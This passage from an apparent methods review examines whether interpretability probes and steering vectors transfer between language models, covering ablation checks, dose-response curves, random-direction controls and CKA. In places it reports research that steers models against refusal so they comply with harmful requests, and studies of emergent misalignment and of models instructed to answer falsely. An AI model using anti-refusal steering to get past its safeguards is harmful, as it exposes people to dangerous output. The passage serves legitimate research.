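That case also illustrates a problem with rescaling a carried probe. Researchers usually standardise activations before training a probe, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. To use the probe's direction on raw activations, they have to divide each weight by the same number, which inflates the weights on coordinates that barely vary. The activations can then have almost no component along the resulting direction, so ablating it removes almost nothing. Jiang treats an ablation as uninterpretable unless the activations' projection onto the probe's direction is at least three times as large as their projection onto random directions.

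In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), behaviour didn't change after an ablation, but the paper draws no causal conclusion because the ablation had failed. At layer 24, the information remained almost fully decodable, with scores of 0.91 to 1.00. At layer 32, removing two to eight directions lowered the scores to about 0.6. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a model at one point in its training did worse than chance on a task with repeated names, and a direction in its activations cleanly encoded whether a name had appeared before. If that direction had been causing the errors, removing it should have improved performance. Removing it made performance worse, while the controls (random directions, orthogonal directions and a decoder trained on shuffled labels) changed almost nothing. The direction therefore affected performance but didn't cause the errors.

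Dictionaries allow a finer version of the test. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B after instructing the model to answer factual questions falsely. They ranked a dictionary's latents once by how closely each latent's direction matched the probe, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to it. The two top-100 lists shared 12 latents. Ablating shared latents changed the answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many were ablated. Ablating the same number of latents found only in the probe-matched list changed 6 per cent of answers, and ablating random latents changed 1 per cent. All the outputs remained valid answers.

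The contrast arises partly because the shared latents were chosen for their influence on the answer. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, the figures were 12.2 per cent for shared latents and 8.5 per cent for probe-only ones. Ablating the shared set also changed the next-token predictions more. Both figures were well above the random baseline of 1 per cent, so a probe's weights do identify some latents that the model uses, along with many that matter little.

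For a carried probe, these results suggest the following order of work:

1. Convert the carried direction to the target's raw coordinates, remove it, and record the change in behaviour and the side effect on neutral text.
2. Fit a fresh probe to the ablated activations. If it still works, continue removing directions until it doesn't.
3. Remove random subspaces of the same dimension.
4. Run the same steps with the native probe, and in the source model with the original probe.

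The second step needs labelled activations from the target model, so a strict test of causal use requires the labels that carrying the probe over was meant to make unnecessary. The last step matters because the source model may never have used the direction, in which case there was no causal use to transfer.

### Reading and steering in three models

Instead of removing a direction, researchers can add it and see whether the behaviour moves as the concept predicts. The difficulty is deciding which direction to add. A good probe has to avoid noise as well as find the concept, and its weights reflect both jobs. Sadeghi and Becker studied the trade-off with the family of directions mentioned earlier,

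$$w_\lambda\;\propto\;(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is again the mean difference, $\Sigma_W$ the within-class covariance and $I$ the identity matrix. With a small $\lambda$ the covariance counts heavily, and the direction approaches the Fisher discriminant, which is the best linear classifier when both classes are normal with the same covariance. With a large $\lambda$ the covariance hardly counts and the direction becomes the mean difference. They measure $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension, so that models of very different scale can be compared.

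For example, take two coordinates with within-class variances of 4 and 0.25, and let $\Delta\mu=(2,1)$. The mean difference gives more weight to the noisier first coordinate and separates the classes with a $d'$ of 1.24. The Fisher discriminant, proportional to $(0.5,4)$, relies almost entirely on the second coordinate and reaches 2.24. At $\lambda=\tau$, $d'$ is 1.57. Suppose the model's behaviour responds only to movement along $\Delta\mu$. The Fisher discriminant then separates the classes best but has the least effect on behaviour, with a push along it having 0.55 times the effect of an equal push along $\Delta\mu$, compared with 0.90 times at $\lambda=\tau$.

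Sadeghi and Becker tested 13 values of $\lambda$ and the mean difference itself in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, at a layer a little before the middle of each model. They used answers from the TruthfulQA benchmark for truthfulness and Yelp reviews for sentiment. Probing worked best near $\lambda=\tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. At equal side effect, steering was strongest between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. For truthfulness, the direction at $\tau$ had only 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, but this depended on the prompts, and the direction at $\tau$ had only 22 to 54 per cent of the mean difference's effect when the probe and the steering used the same texts. In Gemma, the mean difference still steered even though it was a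 nearly useless probe (AUROC 0.596 for truthfulness).

So a weak steering effect from a carried probe is poor evidence that the target model doesn't use the concept. The mean difference needs testing too, and the probe and the mean difference must each be carried by their own rule. Sadeghi and Becker did this for both concepts and all six ordered pairs of the three models, twelve cases in all. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts without concept labels. The table gives the share of the native tool's performance that the carried tool kept, measured by above-chance AUROC for probes and by steering effect at equal side effect for mean differences. The "wrong rule" columns give the results when they swapped the two rules.

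| Concept | Source → target | Probe | Probe, wrong rule | Steering | Steering, wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama → Qwen | 81% | 62% | 64% | 61% |
| Truthfulness | Llama → Gemma | 89% | 10% | 44% | 30% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen → Llama | 83% | 74% | 54% | 39% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 10% | 53% | 21% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma → Llama | 91% | 83% | 62% | −13% |
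| Truthfulness | Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 87% | 69% | −3% |
| Sentiment | Llama → Qwen | 89% | 84% | 93% | 85% |
| Sentiment | Llama → Gemma | 86% | −10% | 72% | 32% |
| Sentiment | Qwen → Llama | 91% | 86% | 65% | 45% |
| Sentiment | Qwen → Gemma | 91% | 17% | 70% | 28% |
| Sentiment | Gemma → Llama | 91% | 86% | 70% | 5% |
| Sentiment | Gemma → Qwen | 91% | 85% | 81% | 7% |

The wrong rule ruins probes carried into Gemma and steering vectors carried out of it. The two rules probably differ most there because Gemma's activations are far larger than the other models' and much of their variation has nothing to do with the concepts. The mistake is harder to spot between Llama and Qwen. A sentiment probe carried from Llama to Qwen by the wrong rule keeps 84 per cent instead of 89, and a researcher who saw only the 84 would have no reason to look for an error. A rotation fitted to the same neutral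 text, for which the two rules are the same, carried probes about as well as the correct rule in ten of the twelve cases. In the other two, which were sentiment probes carried into Gemma, it kept only 57 and 76 per cent.

With the correct rules, the probes kept 81 to 91 per cent and steering with the mean differences kept 44 to 93 per cent. The probe did better in 11 of the 12 cases, and the pattern is stronger for truthfulness, where steering never kept more than 69 per cent. The overall pattern is weaker than the count suggests, because all twelve cases come from three models, so any oddity of one model affects eight of them. The percentages also come from different measures, AUROC for the probes and a change in answer preferences for steering. On the $d'$ scale, the probes' share falls to the 65 to 79 per cent given earlier, and they beat steering in 9 cases.

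Sadeghi and Becker had also fixed thresholds in advance, calling a share of at least 80 per cent strong and one below 50 per cent weak. Under these thresholds, one case (truthfulness from Llama to Gemma) was shared for probing only, two sentiment cases into Qwen were shared for both probing and steering, and nine were inconclusive, mostly because the steering share fell between the thresholds. If $d'$ replaced AUROC, no probe would reach 80 per cent and all twelve cases would be inconclusive. They therefore describe the result as a tendency.

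Some of the steering loss may also come from the maps and not from differences between the models, since the maps predicted 48 to 70 per cent of the variance on new neutral text but only 13 to 47 per cent on the concept texts. Poor fit can't be the whole explanation, because the probes transferred through maps that fitted no better. For truthfulness between Llama and Gemma, the probe kept 89 per cent through a map that explained 15 per cent of the variance on the concept texts, while the mean difference kept 44 per cent through one that explained 26 per cent. The choice of steering direction matters too. When the carried direction and the target's own were both taken at $10\tau$, three of the six truthfulness cases came out close to 100 per cent.

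The same pattern held for a third concept, "this model has no correct answer", tested on the trivia questions. Probes kept 89 to 96 per cent of their above-chance AUROC in another model, or 82 to 92 per cent of $d'$. The carried mean difference produced 30 to 79 per cent of the native increase in "I don't know" answers on questions the target got wrong with low confidence. The native probe's AUROC was further from 1 here, so converting to $d'$ changes the probing percentages less, and they remain higher than the causal ones in all six pairs.

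### A correctness probe that changes few answers

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) makes the strongest published claim that a carried probe can read information a model doesn't use. Usama and Chang gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, commonsense and common misconceptions to 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model they trained a probe to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then tested how well the probe predicted whether the other models were correct. The average accuracy was 66 per cent. Ablating the subspace that the probe relied on changed only 1.5 per cent of answers in a strict test and 5.5 per cent in a looser one. Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode correctness in a shared way but don't use it to produce their answers.

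Both halves of this argument are weaker than they look. The carried probe was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for a probe with shuffled labels. But the models' accuracies ranged from 24.5 to 70.9 per cent, so always guessing the more common outcome for each model would be right 62.9 per cent of the time on average. The carried probe is about three points better than that, although it beat the guess in 78 of 91 pairs of models.

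Accuracy may also have hidden some real signal. A probe from Gemma 2 9B, which solves 71 per cent of the problems, has learned a threshold for a model that is usually right. On a model that solves 24.5 per cent, the probe may predict success far too often with that threshold, even if it ranks the problems well. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it would have shown whether the ranking was good, and a native probe in each target would have shown how much signal there was to transfer. It is also unclear how the probes were applied to the targets, because the models' residual streams have different widths and the paper describes no map between them. When Bakker and Louizos carried ordinary probes without a map between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same width, the probes performed at chance.

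The strict ablation used only the 5 problems that all 14 models had solved. That gives at most 70 answers, so 1.5 per cent is about one changed answer. The looser test used the 224 problems that at least 10 of the 14 models had solved. Eight models had each solved 60 to 100 of these, and 3 to 7 per cent of their answers changed. Usama and Chang don't report how many answers would change after removing a random subspace of the same size, so the 5.5 per cent could be a small real effect or ordinary disturbance. These are also the easiest problems, on which the models are probably most confident and their answers hardest to change.

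They removed only a linear subspace, and they acknowledge that nonlinear interactions could change the conclusion. Jiang's result raises a more basic doubt, that the correctness signal may have survived the ablation. A two-class probe has a single weight vector, so unless they pooled several probes, they removed only one direction, and they didn't report fitting a new probe afterwards. It is also unclear why removing the signal should change an answer, since a model's internal estimate that it is right could affect whether it hedges or says "I don't know" without affecting which option it picks. Sadeghi and Becker measured abstention and found that the mean difference for "unknown" did change behaviour, even when they carried it from another model.

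So the low rates show that removing the subspace Usama and Chang chose doesn't have a large effect on easy questions, but they don't show that the models never use the information.

### Similar representations are weak evidence too

Usama and Chang also measured how similar the models' activations were, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations on the same texts, one text per row, with the averages subtracted. Then

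$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if one model's activations are a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other's, and it needs no map, so it is a tempting way to predict whether a probe will carry over.

CKA is a poor predictor of whether a probe will transfer. The 14 models were more similar on hard problems than on easy ones, with an average CKA of 0.897 on problems that at most 4 of them solved and 0.830 on problems that at least 10 solved. (Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.) Pairs of models also had a higher CKA on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on those where they gave the same answer (0.906). Models with random weights were more similar to each other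 (0.864) than trained models were (0.612). Much of a high score can therefore come from shared architecture and input text, which a probe for correctness doesn't depend on.

CKA similarity depended most on depth. Usama and Chang split each model at the layer where a correctness probe first beat chance. Average CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They infer that interpretability findings about how models process their input should transfer between architectures, but findings about late-layer reasoning should not. This makes the earlier layers a reasonable place to try a carried probe first. The probe still needs to be scored on labelled target data, because it reads a single direction, which may not be among the high-variance directions that CKA weights most.

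## Measuring steering strength and specificity in the target

To test a carried steering vector, researchers add it to the target's activations and score the text the model generates. They compare its effect with that of the native vector, and with that of a different vector of the same size. A study needs both comparisons because some published results look good on the first and poor on the second. Researchers also have to make several choices before they test the carried vector.

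### Fixing the layer and the strength

Any setting that researchers tune on the carried vector gives it an advantage over the native vector and the controls, so they should choose the layer and strength using the native vector alone. For refusal, Armstrong and colleagues chose the layer at half depth before carrying any vectors. They then tried each target's native direction at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 times the typical length of that model's activations on ordinary text. They chose the smallest strength at which the native direction made the model refuse at least half of 64 held-out harmless prompts, and used it for every carried and control vector in the same target. This strength was 0.1 for Gemma-2-27B and 0.8 for Llama-3.1-8B.

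The choice of layer can decide the result. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) reports how often a target model complies with harmful requests when steered against refusal with a vector transferred from another model. From Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B, the rate was 89.5 per cent with a learned matching of layers and 0.3 per cent when layers were paired by relative depth. When the target was Qwen2.5-1.5B, relative depth did better, with 38.5 per cent against 15.3 per cent for the learned matching. Someone who tried only one pairing could easily have concluded that the vector doesn't transfer. These tests again used the target's native steering strength, without tuning it for the transferred vector.

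The transferred and native vectors must also be added at the same token positions. Armstrong and colleagues add the vector at every position, Sadeghi and Becker add it from the last prompt token onward, and some studies add it at a single token. A vector of the same length steers the model far more strongly when added at every position than at a single token.

With 64 prompts, a refusal rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 6 points, so a 10-point gap between two vectors could easily be noise. Comparing the vectors prompt by prompt on the same set reduces the error in that gap.

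### Why one strength is not enough

The result of a sweep over strengths is a dose-response curve. A common way to describe it is the logistic function

$$E(\alpha)=E_0+\frac{E_{\max}-E_0}{1+(m/\alpha)^s},$$

where $E_0$ is the behaviour without steering, $E_{\max}$ is the highest level the vector reaches, $m$ is the strength that gives half of the maximum effect, and $s$ sets how steep the curve is. Pharmacologists call the first kind of difference between two drugs potency (a different $m$) and the second kind efficacy (a different $E_{\max}$). A carried vector can be worse than the native one in either way.

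In the example below, $E_0=0$ and $s=2$. The native vector has $m=0.2$ and a maximum of 80 per cent. Carried vector A has the same maximum but needs twice the strength ($m=0.4$). Carried vector B has the same $m$ as the native vector but a maximum of 50 per cent.

| Strength | Native | Carried A | Carried B | Recovery, A | Recovery, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 5% | 10% | 29% | 62.5% |
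| 0.2 | 40% | 16% | 25% | 40% | 62.5% |
| 0.4 | 64% | 40% | 40% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 64% | 47% | 85% | 62.5% |
| 1.6 | 79% | 75% | 49% | 96% | 62.5% |

A study that measured only at a strength of 0.4 would report 62.5 per cent recovery for both vectors. Increasing the strength would fix most of A's shortfall, since A's recovery ranges from 29 to 96 per cent depending on the strength, but it would not help B, whose recovery is the same at every strength.

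The same ambiguity arises when the model stays fixed and only the context changes. In 2026 experiments on six models, researchers calibrated vectors in single-turn chat and then used them while the same models worked as agents. The usual way to summarize such a change is a gain ratio, the steering effect in the agent setting divided by the effect in chat. In all five cases they could score, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others, so measuring at one strength could have led them to conclude either that the agent setting amplifies steering or that it weakens it. The researchers instead compared the midpoints of the two curves, and found that the midpoint moved up in one model and clearly down in three others. These experiments involved no transfer between models, but a recovery ratio measured at a single strength has the same flaw.

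They also tested whether dividing the strength by the length of a model's activations makes strengths comparable between models. This cut the spread of the midpoints from 479-fold to about 22-fold, but a normalized strength of 0.4 can still have different effects in two models. The right comparison for a carried vector is therefore the native curve in the same target.

Saturation can hide a loss of potency. At the working strengths in Armstrong and colleagues' study, the native direction already makes Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-72B refuse 99 or 100 per cent of harmless prompts, because the strengths on their list mostly double at each step. A transferred direction with half the potency might also reach 100 per cent at those strengths. They checked for this by sweeping every strength for one random seed. Recovery was 95 per cent over the whole range and 102 per cent at the working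 strengths, so in their case measuring at a single strength only slightly overstated recovery.

### Picking the best strength afterwards

Sweeping the steering strength and reporting the best result tends to make a vector look good even if it does nothing, because the best of several noisy measurements is often positive by chance. If a useless vector has an even chance of producing a small positive change at each strength, and the measurements are independent, the best of two is positive 75 per cent of the time and the best of three 87.5 per cent.

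The win rates in Agarwal's cross-architecture study (71.0 per cent for carried vectors, 68.0 for native ones and 65.7 for the baseline) come from the best positive strength for each pair. Selecting the best strength in this way could produce a baseline win rate of about two in three. When the strength was fixed, the average effect of the same carried vectors was −0.004, which is practically zero. Positive and negative effects may have cancelled in that average, but it is not evidence that the vectors usually work at a strength chosen in advance.

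The advantage of the carried vectors over the native ones also rests on very little data. The paired test compares only five differences and gives $t=1.85$ with four degrees of freedom, below the 2.78 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. If the mean difference is 3 points (71.0 − 68.0), its 95 per cent interval runs from about −1.5 to 7.5 points. The carried vectors could therefore be slightly worse than the native ones, or better by three times the gap between the native vectors and the baseline.

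Agarwal also found that steering transferred between architectures works for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters and gets worse below that. Armstrong and colleagues saw no such decline for refusal in their two smallest targets (1.0 and 1.5 billion parameters). The two studies use different concepts, maps and scoring, so the size limit is best treated as specific to Agarwal's set-up until someone tests both approaches on the same task.

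As with Raj's side-effect limits, the remedy is to choose the strength on one set of prompts and report the effect on another. If a study searches for the best strength, it needs to run the same search, with the same number of strengths, for the native and control vectors.

### Coherence and side effects

A high score on the target behaviour means little if the model's output is incoherent. Incoherence also distorts the curve. In the chat-to-agent experiments, none of one model's 200 chat responses was coherent at one high strength. That model's response in the agent setting rose and then fell as the strength increased, and the fitted midpoint was at a strength the researchers had not tested. They excluded that case from their conclusions, but would have missed the problem if they had plotted only the steering effect.

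A simple check is to count degenerate responses. Armstrong and colleagues call a response degenerate if it has fewer than three words or if fewer than 30 per cent of its words are distinct. This check detects repetition and collapse, but not fluent nonsense or answers to a different question. Researchers usually use a language model as a judge to detect those.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents an evaluation suite that scores 23 methods of controlling a model's behaviour, most of them steering methods, on two sizes of Gemma 2. At each strength, a judge scores every response from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expresses the target concept, for fluency and for relevance to the instruction. Separate tests cover knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks, and the suite compares the results with those of the unsteered model.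 The main finding is that no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects. Both the steering effect and the side effects generally increased with strength.

To pick a strength, Yang and colleagues combine the three judge scores in a harmonic mean, with the result set to zero if any score is zero:

$$O=\frac{3}{1/C+1/I+1/F}.$$

$C$, $I$ and $F$ are the scores for concept, relevance and fluency. A response with scores of 2, 2 and 2 gets 2. One that expresses the concept fully but is only partly relevant and fluent (2, 1, 1) gets 1.2, and one that expresses it in gibberish (2, 2, 0) gets 0. Steering so strongly that the output becomes incoherent therefore can't earn a high score. But the combined score doesn't show which of the three fell, so a transfer study should also report them separately. Yang and colleagues acknowledge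 that they chose the steering strengths on the same prompts they used for scoring, which makes those strengths look somewhat better than they are.

They also gave the steered models prompts in languages other than English. The concept often appeared as strongly as before, but the responses became less fluent and less relevant. A transferred vector that passes its coherence check on the calibration prompts can therefore still fail on real users' prompts, and the effect score alone wouldn't show this failure.

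### Language steering between two sizes of Gemma

The experiment by Chen and colleagues on response language is a good case for looking behind an average. They worked with Gemma 2 2B and 9B and 20 European languages. For each language they took the mean activation on text in that language minus the mean on the English translation, and scaled the result to unit length. They then steered by setting the activation's component along this direction $v$ to a fixed value $\bar z$, its average on real text in the language:

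$$h' = h+(\bar z-h^\top v)\,v.$$

For the carried vector, they recomputed $\bar z$ in the target. They tested steering on 163 English prompts that didn't ask for any particular language, and scored it by the share of responses that a language detector identified as the intended language. Without steering, this share was 0 or 1 per cent. The table shows 9 of the 20 languages and the average over all 20.

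| Language | 2B, native | 2B, carried from 9B | 9B, native | 9B, carried from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 69% | 60% | 7% | 56% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
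| Average of all 20 | 54% | 29% | 32% | 22% |

On average, carried vectors keep 54 per cent of the native effect in the 2B model and 70 per cent in the 9B model, but few languages are close to these averages. In the 2B model, six languages (German, Dutch, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese) keep more than 80 per cent, and eight keep less than 10 per cent. The average is therefore not useful to someone who needs to steer towards a particular language, such as Czech.

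The 9B average is misleading for another reason. The 9B model's native vectors for French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese barely work, producing the intended language in 7 to 9 per cent of responses, while the vectors carried from the 2B model do so in 53 to 69 per cent. These four languages supply more than half of the total carried effect. Recovery falls from 70 to 34 per cent if we keep only the 11 languages whose native vector reaches at least 10 per cent, in line with the earlier rule that a native tool must work before it can serve as a reference.

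The French result shows that the 9B model has a direction that makes it write French, so its native vector must have been poor, or the fixed value $\bar z$ gave it the wrong strength. Chen and colleagues used one strength per vector, and a sweep over strengths might have improved the native vector's result. A sweep might also have helped with Greek, where the carried vector reaches 4 per cent and the native one 87. The carried vector could have the wrong direction, or it could need a higher strength.

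Chen and colleagues summarise the transfer with a ratio of carried to native performance, limited to between 0 and 1. They set zero divided by zero to 0 and any other division by zero to 1. In the 9B model, Latvian therefore counts as a complete failure, although the native vector never worked either. Romanian counts as a perfect transfer because carried steering produced one Romanian response out of 163 and native steering produced none. Such cases contribute to the peaks at 0 and 1 in the ratio's distribution. The split between languages is still real, because it also appears in the 2B columns, where every native vector works on at least 19 per cent of prompts.

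Languages more common in web text tended to transfer better. The same researchers also tried vectors for general instructions about a response's format. The results were weaker, and carried vectors never beat native ones. They suspect that the map caused the weaker results, because they had fitted it on ordinary web text without chat markers but took these vectors from the last token of chat-formatted prompts.

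Chen and colleagues report no random-direction control for language steering, but the control matters less here than usual. Steering in a random direction may well damage a model or change its tone, but it is very unlikely to make the model answer in German on 83 per cent of prompts. When a behaviour is rare and structured and would not arise by accident, a strong effect is good evidence that the effect is specific. This does not hold when the vector is meant to remove a behaviour, because general damage to the model can also remove it.

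### Insecure code: a strong effect that any push can produce

The clearest example comes from emergent misalignment, the finding that fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated requests. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) fine-tuned four small models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Ministral-3-3B) on the same set of about 6,000 insecure-code examples. On 115 test prompts, the original models each put code into 4 answers that didn't call for it, and the fine-tuned models each did so in 43 to 76.

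For each of four models, Syed computed a direction by subtracting the original model's mean activation from the fine-tuned model's, at the last layer and the last token of the prompt. Subtracting this direction from the fine-tuned model at the same place should reduce the unwanted code. Syed also used ridge regression to map each direction to the other three models and subtracted it there, which gives 12 ordered pairs. Each time, Syed tested three strengths (0.25, 0.5 and 1 times the vector) and counted only the best one.

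Each direction that worked was then compared with three controls of the same length: a random direction, a direction orthogonal to the real one, and a direction from the wrong layer or the wrong source model. Syed's rule counts the effect as specific only if every control produces less than half the reduction that the real direction does.

| Direction from | Used in | Responses with code | Reduction | Controls that did at least half as well |
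|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 70 → 32 | 38 | None |
| Llama | Llama | 83 → 32 | 51 | None |
| Ministral | Ministral | 55 → 17 | 38 | None |
| Gemma | Gemma | 49 → 28 | 21 | Random, for one seed out of four |
| Gemma | Qwen | 70 → 27 | 43 | Random, wrong layer or source |
| Qwen | Llama | 79 → 33 | 46 | All three |
| Gemma | Llama | 79 → 56 | 23 | All three |
| Qwen | Ministral | 55 → 30 | 25 | Random, orthogonal |
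| Gemma | Ministral | 55 → 35 | 20 | All three |
| Ministral | Llama | 82 → 69 | 13 | All three |

In the remaining six pairs, at most one response changed. Within their own models, three of the four directions clearly beat the controls, and Gemma's was borderline. Between models, a random direction did at least half as well as the transferred one in all six pairs with reductions of 13 to 46 responses, and Syed describes the controls' effects as comparable to the real ones. Without the controls, these reductions would look as impressive as those within models. Gemma's direction removed more code from Qwen than Qwen's own direction did.

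Syed calls such an effect causally real but non-specific, because the push makes the model produce less code and the reduction doesn't depend on the push's direction. The result gives no evidence that the mapped direction represents misalignment in the target, or that the two models share anything. Syed suggests that the suppression reflects the target's sensitivity to being disturbed at that layer. Without controls, the result would have looked like a successful transfer between model families.

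### Dose may explain part of Syed's result

Random directions affected the same three targets very differently in the two halves of the experiment. When Syed tested Qwen with its own direction, random and orthogonal controls changed at most 2 of the 115 responses. When the direction was mapped from Gemma, the random control must have removed code from at least 22. Each control vector has the same length as the vector it is compared with, so the most likely explanation is that the mapped directions were much longer than Qwen's own, though Syed doesn't report the lengths.

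Vector length may also explain why some models worked better as sources. Syed found that Gemma's direction worked in all three other models, Qwen's in two, Ministral's in one and Llama's in none, and reads this as a difference between strong and weak donors. The gap between original and fine-tuned activations, measured in standard deviations, follows the same order: 614 for Gemma, 96 for Qwen, 24 for Ministral and 19 for Llama. A source that moved further during fine-tuning would give a longer vector, and probably a longer mapped vector too. Two rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24, so this is only suggestive. A sweep of the mapped direction and the random control, with every strength expressed as a share of the target's activation length, would show whether the mapped direction works at some lower strength where the random one doesn't.

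The experiment also couldn't test whether later layers respond to the mapped concept, because it intervened on the last layer's output, where the only remaining step turns the activation into a prediction. Intervening there at the last prompt token can directly change only the first generated token, and the rest of the response changes because it follows from a different opening. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), which studied steering vectors trained to improve reasoning, found that the last-layer vector acted much like swapping the first generated token. If an unwanted answer begins with a code block, any intervention that changes the first token might prevent it, which may explain why random directions worked.

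The score came from a pattern-matching rule that counted responses with code or references to insecure code. The rule agreed with human labels on all 60 responses that Syed checked, but it would count a garbled response without code as a success. The paper gives no coherence scores, although Syed's definition of a causal effect excludes incoherent outputs. The paper describes all 115 prompts as non-coding, but 15 are in a category called "coding", where code is a reasonable answer.

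The counts are noisy. Without steering, the fine-tuned Llama model gave 72 responses with code in one run and 83 in another, a difference of 11. The smallest reduction that Syed counts as causal, from Ministral to Llama, is 13, and the threshold is only 2. The large reductions are well beyond this noise. On 12 further prompts not used to build the directions, each model's own direction reduced code responses from 9 to 3 in Qwen, 7 to 1 in Llama, 5 to 1 in Gemma and 3 to 0 in Ministral. These results are encouraging, but the sample is very small.

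Armstrong and colleagues used ridge regression, as Syed did, and their refusal directions passed the controls. Syed's experiment therefore doesn't show that linear maps can't transfer specific steering between architectures.

### Strength, direction and behaviour

Potency and specificity are linked, because random directions have larger effects at higher strengths. Suppose that in the earlier example a random control has an effect of 0, 0, 2, 15 and 50 per cent at the five strengths. The native vector reaches 64 per cent at a strength of 0.4, where the control reaches 2. Carried vector A also reaches 64 per cent, but only at 0.8, where the control reaches 15. It needs a strength of 1.6 to match the native vector's 75 per cent at 0.8, and at 1.6 the control reaches 50. A carried vector that needs more strength to match the native one can therefore be much less specific. The strengths worth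 comparing are those at which the native vector works, the random control does little and the model stays coherent. If the carried vector has no effect in that range, a strong effect above it is poor evidence of transfer.

It also helps to test both addition and subtraction, since a vector for a concept should increase the behaviour when added and reduce it when subtracted. When Syed added each model's misalignment direction to its original version, the number of responses with unwanted code rose from 4 to 14 in Qwen and didn't change in the other three models. Subtraction worked much better than addition, even for the native directions that beat their controls. The directions may therefore capture something that fine-tuning added and that the model can't use without its other changed weights. A carried vector should be compared with the native vector when both are added or both subtracted,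 so its failure to induce the behaviour counts against the transfer only if the native vector succeeds.

The controls so far test whether other directions would have had the same effect, but a vector can pass them all and still do something broader than its label suggests. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) takes vectors meant to correct a model's reasoning errors and applies them to kinds of problem the model already solves. In many cases the vector pushed the model towards one answer regardless of the problem instead of repairing its reasoning.

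Suppose a model judges whether arguments are valid, and calls 60 of 100 valid arguments invalid. Steering raises the number it gets right from 40 to 90, and no random direction has a similar effect. But on 100 invalid arguments, the number it gets right falls from 95 to 50. The total rises only from 135 to 140 out of 200, so most of the 50-point gain came from a general tendency to say "valid". Testing a carried vector only on the cases it should fix would miss this, and so would comparing it with a native vector that has the same fault. Both vectors also need to be tested on cases where steering should change nothing.

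## Why a close geometric match can hide a changed causal role

A tool transferred to a new model can match that model's activations almost perfectly and still play a different causal role there. Reconstruction error, cosine similarity and centred kernel alignment (CKA) all compare activations or directions, and reconstruction error and CKA weight each direction by how much it varies. A direction's causal role depends on what later layers do with it, and they may rely heavily on a direction that hardly varies. A made-up model with three coordinates can show how this happens.

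### Three coordinates, one of which matters

Suppose that half of all texts contain some concept, and let $s$ be $+1$ for those texts and $-1$ for the rest. At one layer, the source model's activation has three coordinates:

- $h_1$ is noise with a variance of 90 and has nothing to do with the concept.
- $h_2$ is $3s$ plus noise with a variance of 0.9, so its total variance is 9.9.
- $h_3$ is $0.3s$ plus noise with a variance of 0.01, so its total variance is 0.1.

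The later layers compute one output, $y=h_3$, and the model answers "yes" when $y$ is positive. So $h_3$ is the only coordinate that affects the answer, and it accounts for 0.1 of a total variance of 100. The sign of $h_2$ and the sign of $h_3$ each identify the concept about 99.9 per cent of the time.

Suppose a dictionary drops the third coordinate and returns $(h_1,h_2,0)$. Its FVU is $0.1/100$, or 0.001, which would look excellent in a transfer report. But if we splice it in, $y$ is always 0 and the model's answers no longer depend on the text. A probe on the reconstruction still finds the concept 99.9 per cent of the time, because $h_2$ is intact. CKA between the activations and their reconstructions is above 0.99999. Even a dictionary that dropped both $h_2$ and $h_3$, and so lost the concept entirely, would have a CKA of 0.994, because the squares of the largest variances dominate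 CKA. The loss after splicing would reveal the damage if questions about this concept appeared in the test text often enough to affect the average.

Suppose that the dictionary is perfect and the target has exactly the same activations as the source, but its later layers compute $y=-h_3$ instead of $y=h_3$. Something like this could happen if the source refuses requests that mention weapons, but fine-tuning has made the target treat the same mention as a cue to help with a crime novel. FVU is 0, CKA is 1, every latent is active on the same tokens, and the probe is as accurate as before. Splicing in the reconstruction changes nothing, since it equals the activation. But adding $(0,0,1)$ to the activation raises $y$ by 1 in the source and lowers it by 1 in the target.

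Comparing the carried vector with a native one may not reveal that the effect has reversed. A native vector built from the same labelled texts has the same direction, because the activations are the same. Both vectors lower $y$ by 1, so recovery is $(-1)/(-1)$, or 100 per cent. To notice the reversal, researchers have to compare the effect in the target with the effect in the source.

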